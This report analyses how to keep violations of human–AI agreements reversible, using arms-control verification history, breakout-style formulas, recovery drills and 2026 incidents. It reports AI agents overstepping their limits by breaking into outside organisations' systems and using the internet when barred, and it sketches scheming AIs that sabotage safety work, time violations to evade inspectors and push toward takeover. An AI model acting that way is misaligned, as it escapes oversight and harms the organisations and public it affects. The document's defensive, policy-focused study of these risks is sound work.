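# Designing human–AI agreements so that any violation stays reversible

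## Why detecting a violation is not enough

In a human–AI agreement, people and an AI system each commit to do something, or to leave something alone, in return for what the other side offers. People would want such an agreement with an AI whose aims may differ from their own, since an AI that reliably wanted what they want would need no inducement. Such an AI may also break the agreement, openly or in secret. Watching it closely solves only part of this problem, as diplomats found when they negotiated Cold War arms-control treaties with an adversary they did not trust and could not fully observe. A violation that is detected too late, or that nobody is able or willing to respond to, benefits the violator almost as much as one that stays hidden.

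### What an agreement with an AI could be

People propose different agreements depending mainly on how powerful they expect the AI to be. For systems of the near future, *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests paying for cooperation. A schemer is an AI that hides its own aims behind good behaviour, and an early schemer is one too weak to have a real chance of ending up in control (Redwood Research draws the line at about 1%). The developer would give a foundation money earmarked for the AI's interests, which the AI could spend on anything harmless. In return, the AI would show how its aims differ from its developer's, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security holes it knows about and not try to take over the company. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side.

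An AI is not a legal person, so it could not go to court if the developer kept the money. Under the Redwood Research proposal, human trustees at the foundation would make contracts on its behalf. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further and propose that AIs themselves be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans would grant AIs legal standing and pay for what they produce, and AIs would provide labour. AIs would also have a reason to avoid conflict, because, Salib and Goldstein argue from game theory, many small trades over time are worth more to both sides than a fight.

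Treaty-like agreements with a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, are hypothetical because no such AI exists. Humans would concede a share of resources or of control over the future, and the AI would leave them the rest. Redwood Research doubts that this would work, because an AI that always prefers more to less and could probably win everything has little reason to settle. The offer would have to be enormous, and even larger to make up for the AI's doubt that humans would honor it.

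An AI may also be unable to promise good conduct in a way that people can check at the time. Redwood Research's proposal would postpone part of the checking until better tools let people examine the AI's motives directly. That delay is acceptable only if a breach can't cause its worst harm in the meantime. The proposal opens with a fictional example of such harm, in which a March 2028 model quietly sabotages safety work but never tries to seize power. Nobody finds out, and that December the developer deploys a more capable misaligned successor, which goes on to take over.

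### How much verification is enough

Arms controllers who did not trust the other party had to ask how much verification was enough. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates the American dispute over this question to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. Earlier treaties had been easy to check from outside, or nobody had thought it important to check them. SALT covered important weapons, and nobody could be certain of compliance. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested an absolute, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, and instead graded their confidence from high to very low.

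President Nixon told his SALT delegation that an agreement had to be "adequately verifiable", and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US arms-control agency. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met this standard if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk "in time for the United States to respond effectively". Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the SALT II treaty by arguing that the Soviet Union faced what he called a double bind. It would gain too little from cheating small enough to hide to justify the political risk, and the United States would detect any cheating large enough to matter in time to respond.

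The double bind depended on the size of 1970s arsenals. Both sides already had so many weapons that, as SIPRI explains, any significant gain took a large effort, and a large effort is hard to hide. *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979) puts rough numbers on this. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch every stage except research. Even if each of the other four had a 50% chance of escaping notice, all four would escape only about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power), and a major programme took at least ten years. The calculation assumes that hiding one stage does not help to hide the next, so it overstates the chance of detection. Still, a slow violation gives the other side more chances to notice it. An AI that already controls the machinery it would misuse may need no large, visible build-up, in which case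 the double bind fails.

How much cheating a party can tolerate also depends on what it already has. SIPRI discusses a proposal to end the production of bomb material, under which monitoring would count as adequate if it could detect secret production above 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. An extra 1% a year would hardly upset the strategic balance, but it would amount to a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and 1% of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 warheads. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

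Critics wanted a stricter standard than "adequate" verification. Some held that even small violations matter, because a party that gets away with them learns that it can try bigger ones. Others nearly demanded proof that no cheating existed anywhere, which no monitoring system can supply. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *The Verification Issue*, called this a more stringent test that emphasized inspectors on the ground, while SIPRI thought the new word did little more than mark a break with the past.

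Paul Nitze's explanation of the INF Treaty's verification standard supports SIPRI on the main point. Nitze, who had led the American side in the early talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), spoke to the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. The State Department's printed text of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said the president's standard of effective verification meant that the United States wanted to be sure the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if it had, "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary", which is almost word for word the test from the 1970s.

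*Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes a fuller version that Nitze gave in the Senate hearings, in which the response must "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This addition suits agreements with an AI because many small gains could add up to a large one.

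Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. But it could not test the missile, train troops to use it or maintain a base for it without being seen, so a hidden force would lose its value over time. American monitoring did miss some missiles. Early in 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, a type the treaty covered, and the United States learned for the first time that Moscow had transferred 72 of them to three allies before the treaty came into force. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. Washington concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith, but that the treaty had on balance made the West safer. The monitoring failure did little harm because the Soviet Union gained little from the missiles.

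### Iklé's question

The phrase "in time to respond" assumes that somebody will respond. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms-control agency, challenged that assumption years before SALT, first in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and then in *After Detection—What?* (1961). A party tempted to cheat compares what it would gain with what it would lose, and most of the loss comes from the injured party's response, not from exposure itself. Even a very high chance of detection will therefore not deter a violator that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb that response. A government entering an agreement has to plan its response as carefully as its inspections.

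*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts how Iklé found most of the possible responses to a violation inadequate. The world soon forgets a violation. Economic and political sanctions may restrain a cautious violator but not an adventurous one, and the injured party may not want to endanger its other policies over a breach it can no longer prevent. Iklé divided military responses into restorative measures, which bring back the situation that existed before the agreement, and punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than before it cheated, for instance through an arms build-up. Restorative measures deter weakly, because a cheat who risks only a return to the start may as well try ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Punitive measures deter better, but the injured party has to pay for the build-up and risk a renewed arms race.

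Governments often leave a detected violation unanswered because responding would harm their other interests. In *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation scholar Ranger (1987) describes an Italian heavy cruiser that put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936 after an accidental explosion. British dockyard staff measured it and found it at least 10% over the 10,000 tons that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. After much discussion, Britain did nothing because it wanted better relations with Italy. Ranger chose his cases to argue against an INF treaty without built-in penalties. He also calls the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a militarily significant violation that the United States failed to answer, whereas Hafemeister considers it a clear violation but not a militarily significant one. If Hafemeister is right, a mild response was not a serious failure.

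Other sources besides Ranger support the general pattern. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, is far friendlier to arms control, but he calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Roberts adds that states seldom help to punish a breach that does not threaten them, and that allies often distrust the evidence when one government presents it.

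A country that relies on an AI for an essential service would face a sharper form of the British predicament, because it would have to confront the same party that keeps the service running. Punishing an AI is harder to picture than punishing a state, although the escrow money in the Redwood Research proposal would at least give it something to lose. Restoration is easier to plan for and protects people even when it does not deter. But Iklé's objection still applies to it, because an AI that risks only a return to the starting position has little to fear from attempting a violation.

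### Violations that people can still undo

Suppose a government lets an AI run some of the country's food depots. The AI orders the grain, schedules the lorries, keeps the stock records and controls the locks. The agreement requires it to run only those depots, keep honest records and give a depot back on request. A violation is any act by the AI that breaks these terms. It could be open, such as refusing to give a depot back, or secret, such as taking over the ordering system of a depot that human managers still run.

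If the AI takes over one depot more than the agreement allows, the managers can drive there, change the locks, count the sacks, phone the suppliers and carry on. This violation is reversible because humans can still undo its effects with the means they have when they act, regardless of what the government had when it signed the agreement. Once the experienced managers have retired and the suppliers accept orders only from the AI's system, the same violation may be irreversible.

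Each depot the AI adds makes the country harder to feed without it. Once the AI controls enough of them, cutting it off would leave people hungry before anyone could get the depots running again, and the government could no longer take back what it had handed over. That amount of control is the point of no return, and the AI may reach it while the shops are full and nothing looks wrong.

The response window is the time between people detecting the violation and the AI reaching the point of no return. In that time, they have to settle what the evidence means, decide to act, and resume running the depots themselves. If the AI reaches that point before anyone notices, there is no response window, and people detect the violation too late to reverse it.

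In these terms, Nitze's standard requires a response window long enough for people to respond. They can meet it by detecting violations sooner, with more inspectors, independent stock counts or tools that read an AI's internal workings. They can also make a violation slower to succeed and quicker to undo. For example, they can keep managers who can still run a depot, limit how many depots the AI can gain at once, hand depots over a few at a time, or leave some with a separate operator.

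This report covers the second approach, keeping violations reversible. Its advantage is that people can test most of it on themselves. A government can find out whether its managers can still run a depot by hand by having them do it. Finding out whether the AI is cheating is harder, because the AI may be better at hiding than people are at looking. Detection is still necessary, since nobody can undo a violation that nobody notices, but it can be slower. How much slower depends on how fast the AI can gain control and how long people need to decide and recover, and a short formula relates these. The drawback is that a country gives up part of what it wanted the AI for when it keeps spare managers on the payroll and holds depots back from a more capable operator.

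## The condition a reversible agreement must meet

People can undo a violation if they finish recovering before the AI reaches the point of no return. Before signing, a government can estimate, at least roughly, the quantities that determine both times, and one inequality relates these quantities.

### Counting the days

Let H, the holding, be the control the AI already has under the agreement on the day a violation begins. In the depot example, H is the number of depots the government has handed over. The AI then takes r more depots a day, its gain rate, so after t days it controls H + rt depots. The point of no return is N depots.

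People meanwhile go through three delays, one after another. They need D days to notice the violation (the detection time), C days to settle what the evidence means and decide to act (the decision time), and F days to get the depots running without the AI (the recovery time). They are back in charge D + C + F days after the violation began. The violation is reversible if the AI is still short of the point of no return on that day:

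H + r(D + C + F) < N

Subtracting H from both sides and dividing by r turns this into a comparison of two lengths of time. People need D + C + F days, and the AI needs (N − H)/r days, which is the time to no return. Moving C and F to the other side leaves the detection time on its own:

D < (N − H)/r − C − F

The right-hand side is the tolerable detection time, the longest that a violation can go unnoticed and still be reversible. If it is negative, people could not reverse the violation in time even if they noticed it the moment it began.

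The depot formula is a simple one, modelled on the breakout calculations that analysts made for Iran's nuclear programme. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers aimed to keep it at twelve months or more for over a decade, as the Arms Control Association explains in *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The deal limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and 6,104 installed centrifuges, of which only 5,060 could enrich uranium for the first ten years. The stockpile corresponds to H, the centrifuges set r, and N is enough material for one bomb. Whether twelve months was long enough depended on how soon inspectors would notice a violation and how quickly other governments could respond. The depot formula adds these delays, which the breakout figure leaves out.

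Breakout time has two weaknesses that also apply to the depots. First, it measures only how long a country needs to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb, so it made Iran look closer to a usable weapon than it was. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, build a device and fit it to a missile, which the Association expected to take several months or longer. The Association also thought Iran very unlikely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single bomb. Second, breakout time can understate the danger because it counts only declared centrifuges. American intelligence agencies thought that Iran, if it wanted a bomb, would more likely use secret plants than declared ones. A government estimating N for its depots could likewise put the point of no return too early or too late. If the AI had quietly gained control of ten depots that the managers believed were theirs, its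 violation would have started earlier than anyone thought, and part of the time to no return would already have passed.

### The depots in numbers

The numbers in the depot example are invented. Suppose the point of no return is 100 depots (N = 100), and the agreement gives the AI 40 (H = 40). When the AI starts to cheat, it takes over two more depots a day (r = 2). Inspectors notice after 18 days (D = 18), ministers take 10 days to decide (C = 10), and putting human managers back in charge takes 60 days (F = 60).

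The violation becomes irreversible after (100 − 40)/2 = 30 days, but people need 18 + 10 + 60 = 88 days to detect and reverse it. When the inspectors notice on day 18, the AI already has 76 depots, and only 12 days remain for a response that takes 70. The tolerable detection time is 30 − 10 − 60 = −40 days. Even if the government hired any number of inspectors, or bought a perfect tool for reading the AI's internal workings, the agreement would still fail by 40 days.

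That verdict assumes that the AI keeps taking depots until people have finished recovering. If ministers could freeze its expansion on day 28, when they decided to act, it would have 96 depots, four short of the point of no return, and the managers would have the 60 days they need. But the AI runs the locks, the lorries and the order books, so stopping it is a large part of the recovery. It might also expand faster once it noticed people trying to stop it. A government should show that it can carry out a freeze before relying on one.

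Each measure that makes violations easier to undo changes one term in the formula. The table gives the value each term would need for the agreement to meet the condition if the other terms stayed the same.

| Measure | Term | Invented value | Value needed on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep managers, stocks and tools for running depots by hand | F | 60 days | Under 2 days |
| Cap how fast the AI can take depots | r | 2 a day | Under 0.68 a day |
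| Hand depots over in stages, so that it holds fewer | H | 40 depots | None (even at zero, the AI needs only 50 days) |
| Keep separate operators and reserves | N | 100 depots | Over 216 depots |
| Watch more closely | D | 18 days | None (people still need 70 days) |
| Agree on the response in advance | C | 10 days | None (people still need 78 days) |

No government could put 40 depots back under human management in two days, so it would have to combine measures, each of which has drawbacks. Shortening recovery by a day adds a day to the tolerable detection time. Holding back one more depot, or being able to lose one more, adds half a day, because the AI takes two a day. The time to no return is inversely proportional to the gain rate r, so equal cuts to r add more time as r falls. Cutting r from 2 depots a day to 1 extends the time from 30 days to 60, and cutting it to half a depot a day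 extends it to 120.

### If the AI speeds up

A constant two depots a day is probably too kind to the government. Each depot the AI takes brings lorries, supplier accounts and records that could help it take the next one. Suppose instead that it starts at two a day and doubles its rate every ten days. Its rate on day t is then r × e^(gt), where g = ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 a day. Adding up the gains from day 0 to day t gives (r/g)(e^(gt) − 1) depots. Setting this equal to N − H and solving for t gives the new time to no return:

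(1/g) ln(1 + g(N − H)/r)

With the invented numbers, g(N − H)/r is 0.069 × 60/2, or about 2.08. The logarithm of 3.08 is about 1.12, and dividing by g gives about 16 days instead of 30. The AI passes the point of no return two days before the inspectors notice anything on day 18. By then it has about 112 depots, and there is no response window.

Even if the inspectors were counting depots, they could hardly tell early on whether the AI's rate was growing or constant. On day 10 the AI would have 69 depots if the rate were growing and 60 if it were constant. The time the AI needs also depends a good deal on how quickly the rate doubles. It would need 23 days if the rate doubled every 30 days, but only 12 if it doubled every five.

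Extra room also helps less when the violation speeds up. If the government could lose 60 more depots before the point of no return (N = 160), the time to no return would double from 30 days to 60 at a constant rate, but would rise only from 16 days to about 24 if the rate doubled every ten days. With a doubling rate, the time grows only logarithmically with the room. For the same reason, capping only the opening rate does little against an AI that speeds up. The violator will eventually run short of lorries or of depots to take, but it only has to sustain this growth for about two weeks.

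### If nobody knows when the inspectors will notice

Detection times vary, so 18 days is better read as an average. In the simplest model, inspectors have the same chance of noticing the violation every day, about 5%, however long it has lasted. The detection time then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 18 days. If L is the tolerable detection time in days, the chance that inspectors notice too late is exp(−L/18).

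In the original example, the tolerable detection time L is negative, so the inspectors are certain to be too late. Suppose a mix of other measures raises L to 20 days. If detection always took exactly 18 days, the agreement would meet the condition with two days to spare. But if 18 days is only the average, the inspectors notice too late 33% of the time. At L = 35 days, the chance of noticing too late is 14%. Reducing it to 5% requires an L of 54 days, and 1% requires 83.

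The risk depends only on the ratio of L to the average detection time. A government with L = 20 could reach the same 5% by improving its inspections until they detected violations in under seven days on average. Slower detection is tolerable if L increases in proportion. Doubling the average detection time from 18 to 36 days, for example, leaves the risk at 14% if L also doubles, from 35 to 70.

Extra room cannot make up for violations that inspectors would never find. If inspectors cannot detect one in ten violations, the probability of being too late rises from 33% to about 40% at L = 20 and from 14% to 23% at L = 35, and no amount of extra room brings it below 10%.

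The daily chance of detection may not stay constant. A bigger violation should be easier to see, as Harold Brown argued about Soviet cheating, in which case the chance rises as the AI takes more depots. But a patient violator, one that keeps the terms until a violation would succeed, could lower the chance by waiting for a week when the inspectors are short-staffed or by first learning what they look at.

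Better ways to detect violations may not arrive soon enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways countries could check each other's AI projects and judged that the vast majority still needed years of research. Physical access, such as inspectors visiting data centres and counting chips, could often substitute for the missing technology. They also thought that the AI systems of 2024 could probably be designed to refuse to violate international agreements after a few years' work, but that this might be extremely difficult for later systems.

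### How long noticing took in 2026

Nobody has timed how long people take to notice that an AI has broken an agreement with them, because no such agreement exists. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents went beyond their instructions or the limits of a test and got into other organisations' computers. The agents had promised nothing, and nobody had set up inspections to check compliance, but the dates show how long the incidents went unnoticed and how long the news then took to reach people who could act on it.

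An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a full timeline based on government documents, which put the incident in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had noted it by 12 August, 54 days later. After another 29 days, on 10 September, the team emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email.

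The portal's operators had noticed nothing in almost three months. Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The news took 38 days to get from OpenAI's note to the Prime Minister's office, nearly four times the ten days that the depot example allows for a decision, and nobody had yet needed to make a drastic decision.

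Things went faster at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems over 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and stopped it two days later, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to the discovery on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed this the next day.

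Those nine days count from the break-in, but there were earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. They repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents were misbehaving again. Counting from the first sighting, OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand the problem. In the formula, a violation that an inspector has seen still counts as undetected if nobody who can act on it has been told.

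OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and on 24 July found three cases among 141,006 test runs, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed either. It published its findings on 30 July, as O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic attributed the cases mainly to how the tests were run. The search took a day to find a case that had been in the logs for about three months, so most of the detection time passed before anybody looked.

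Two more cases have come out since. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* says that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during tests in May, which became public only by late September. The second case involved an agent that a security researcher was testing, which got into an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first access to 25 October. The agent copied records in bulk on 30 October, and the company noticed later that day. It began telling customers on 2 November and learned who was responsible when the researcher came forward between 3 and 5 November. Most of the loss came at the end of the five days, which fits the accelerating version of the formula better than the constant-rate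 version.

The last column of the table applies each delay to the invented depots, with the AI starting at 40 and taking two a day.

| Incident | From first activity to noticing or tracing it | From then to telling those affected | Depots the AI would hold by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 148 |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 58 |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 210 to 268 |
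| WorkOS | 5 days | 3 days | 50 |

In two of the four cases, the AI would have passed 100 depots long before anyone noticed, so the invented 18 days is not an extreme guess, though four incidents are far too few to estimate an average. The sample is also skewed, since it includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found. However, a government with an agreement to enforce would presumably look harder than companies that did not expect anything to be wrong. The incidents give no evidence about recovery time, because nobody relied on these agents. WorkOS could disconnect its tool from the internet the day it noticed, but a country cannot shut off its food supply.

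### Whether the AI would try

An AI might also keep the agreement because breaking it isn't worth the risk. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyzes this separate condition for states. In its model, states A and B divide a disputed prize worth 1 in every period. In each period, B can invest in an attempt to acquire new weapons, which may fail, and A can monitor B, which may or may not reveal the attempt. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share in return for not arming. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both go back to what they would do without one.

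Such a deal can deter B from cheating in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ (between 0 and 1) is how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now;
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt at new weapons succeeds;
- τ is the chance that A's monitoring reveals an attempt;
- S is the surplus, meaning what both sides together gain from the deal over what they would get after it collapsed, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward;
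- k is what an attempt costs B;
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons;
- V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it.

The left side is B's expected loss from the attempt. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and A detects it. The probability of losing the reward is λ + τ(1 − λ). The right side is B's incentive to try, which is the chance of success times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The loss and the gain both come a period later, so both are multiplied by δ.

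In an example with invented values, δ = 0.95, τ = 0.3, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 10. With this δ the whole prize is worth 20 over all time, so the reward S is a tenth of it and the gain from successful cheating, W − V, is half. If an attempt has a 0.1 chance of success per period, the left side is 0.95 × 0.37 × 2, or 0.70, and the right side is 0.85, so B will cheat. If the chance is 0.05, the left side falls only to 0.64 but the right side falls to 0.375, so B keeps the deal.

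The less likely a violation is to succeed in any one period, the less monitoring it takes to deter. To deter B, A would have to detect 39% of attempts at λ = 0.1 but only 16% at λ = 0.05. Coe and Vaynman similarly conclude that a state needs closer monitoring the faster and more reliably it could arm, and the more difference the new weapons would make. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs make less difference when added to a hundred.

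If B is the AI and A the government, the measures that keep violations reversible also affect this inequality. A cap on how fast the AI can take depots lowers λ, because the AI is less likely to pass the point of no return before anyone stops it. Letting managers take the depots back lowers W, because a successful grab is then worth less.

An agreement can still pass one test and fail the other. If S is large enough, the inequality holds even where people could never recover from a violation, and the agreement then works only if the AI weighs its chances as assumed in the model. An agreement can also let people undo any violation but cost the AI almost nothing for trying, which was Iklé's complaint about restorative measures. The AI may then try again and again.

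The two conditions also require different knowledge. A government can measure its own recovery time by running a drill. To use the deterrence condition, it has to know what the AI would gain and forgo, and how much the AI cares about the future. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know all of this. That assumption may be reasonable for two states that have studied each other for decades, but it is much less safe for an AI whose aims people cannot read.

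Coe and Vaynman show that if being monitored has no drawback for B, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. In the depot example, no level of monitoring is enough. The results differ because a cheating B in their model is no stronger than it would have been without a deal, so A loses nothing by signing, whereas the depot agreement itself gives the AI 40 depots. If the AI cheats, the government is 40 depots worse off than if it had never signed, and even perfect monitoring would not get them back.

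### Why closer monitoring can cost the deal

Monitoring usually has a drawback for the state that submits to it. Inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to be open enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but not so open that this state does better by using what it learns to attack or to build up its own arms. If catching cheating requires more openness than is safe, the two sides cannot make a deal.

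Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have needed because it feared they would expose its weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these two settings and the Cold War account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That doesn't show that the trade-off between transparency and security caused all of this spending, and they claim only that the trade-off was severe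 at some point in each setting.

Tools that let people read an AI's plans well enough to catch it cheating might also show them how to retrain it or avoid giving it what they promised. An AI that expects this has a reason to refuse inspection, even if it means to keep the agreement. People face a similar problem. An AI that wants proof that they are keeping their promises may ask to see their supplies, staffing and emergency plans, and would then know how long they could manage without it.

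When violations take longer to succeed, an agreement needs less monitoring. In the worked example, halving a violation's chance of success in each period reduces the monitoring an AI must accept from a level that catches 39% of attempts to one that catches 16%. This makes some agreements possible that would otherwise fail because neither side could accept the inspections.

The threat behind the inequality must also be believable. A punishes B by ending the deal and going back to operating without it. In the example, the government can do that only by running the depots itself, which takes it 60 days. An AI that knows this has little reason to expect the punishment.

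## Keeping the ability to run things without the AI

Recovery time is the only term in the formula that people can shorten without learning anything about the AI. It depends on their fallback capability, meaning the people, tools, stocks and legal powers that let them run a function without the AI. In the hypothetical depot example, recovery takes 60 days, twice as long as the AI needs to reach the point of no return. To shorten it, the government has to list the functions it handed over, work out what each one takes to run by hand, and time its staff doing it. It then has to repeat this work because staff leave and skills fade.

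### What a fallback has to contain

The AI starts with the four jobs in the table below. After a year it will probably be doing others that nobody wrote down, such as moving grain before it spoils or placating a supplier whose payment is late. Because nobody assigned these jobs, nobody plans to take them back, and the managers learn about them when the AI stops and grain starts to rot. Watching a depot at work for a week is a better basis for the list of jobs to take back than reading the agreement.

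| Job | People and tools | Stocks and records | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering grain | Buyers whom the suppliers know, with phones | A paper list of suppliers and prices; some weeks of reserve grain | Authority to place orders and cancel the AI's |
| Scheduling lorries | Dispatchers who know the routes, with radios | Printed routes; fuel | Authority to requisition lorries |
| Keeping stock records | Clerks with scales | A recent hand count | A right to enter and count without asking the AI |
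| Controlling the locks | Locksmiths and guards | Mechanical keys and spare locks | Ownership of the buildings |

The last column is easy to forget. A manager who can open the door may still have no right to buy grain if the supply contracts are in somebody else's name. If AIs could hold property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, the AI might own the lorries. Parliament would have to legislate in advance for the power to requisition them, since a new law could easily take longer than the ten days the example allows for a decision.

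EU financial law already contains a duty of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for outside IT services that support a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients get. It must document its exit plan, test it and review it periodically. It must also identify an alternative and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The contract must include a transition period in which the old provider keeps the service going.

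A government could copy most of this into an agreement with an AI, but the transition period would not work after a violation, because it relies on the goodwill of the provider the firm is leaving. The Act also sets no maximum number of days for an exit, and the depot agreement would need one.

### Timing the recovery

In a drill to test the plan, inspectors pick a depot, cut the AI off from it and time how long the managers take to get it receiving, recording and shipping grain at its normal rate. If the managers have a week's notice, they will track down the keys and call in a retired colleague beforehand, so the measured time will be shorter than it would be without warning.

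Timing the recovery of one depot doesn't show how long it would take to recover all of them, because the same crews have to do the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crew needs five days to take back one depot, and that the AI holds 96 depots when ministers decide to act on day 28. Eight crews would have to recover 12 depots each, which would take 60 days, even though each drill took only five. With 32 crews, each would recover three depots, and the work would take 15 days. These figures ignore any depots the AI takes in the meantime. The government should therefore sometimes drill several depots at once, to see whether their plans rely on the same crews, lorries and phone lines.

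How many depots to drill depends on how rare a hidden fault might be. If the fallback would fail at four of the AI's 40 depots and inspectors pick ten at random, they miss all four about 30% of the time. If they pick 20, that falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that nobody knows in advance which depots the inspectors will choose. An AI that could guess might quietly fix the fallback at those depots before the drill.

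Recovery from real emergencies can take anywhere from hours to months. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the American grid's information-sharing centre, the companies switched to manual operation, sent crews to the substations and restored power within hours. When ransomware hit Ireland's health service on 14 May 2021, the service switched off its IT systems to contain the attack. According to PwC's review, *Conti Cyber Attack on the HSE* (2021), the service had decrypted all its servers and restored 99% of its applications by 21 September, 130 days after the attack.

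In the depot formula, a recovery time of a few hours would give a tolerable detection time of almost 20 days, enough for inspectors who notice after 18. A recovery time of 130 days would give −110 days. But the few hours in Ukraine were the time taken to restore the service, while the 130 days in Ireland were the time taken to restore the computers. Irish hospitals kept treating patients using paper records, though many appointments were cancelled. Two months after the Ukrainian attack, the American emergency team for industrial control systems reported that the three distributors were still working under constraints. The Ukrainians recovered quickly because they could supply electricity without the systems they had lost. A government should measure how long it takes to get food moving again, which may be much less than the time needed to restore the software.

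In the example, suppose the government trains enough crews to cut recovery from 60 days to 15. The tolerable detection time rises from −40 days to 5. The agreement still fails because inspectors take 18 days to notice a violation, but faster detection can now help.

### How quickly people lose the skill

Skills that people no longer use fade between drills. Researchers have mostly studied this in medicine and aviation, where a machine already does part of a skilled person's job.

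Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. In these examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

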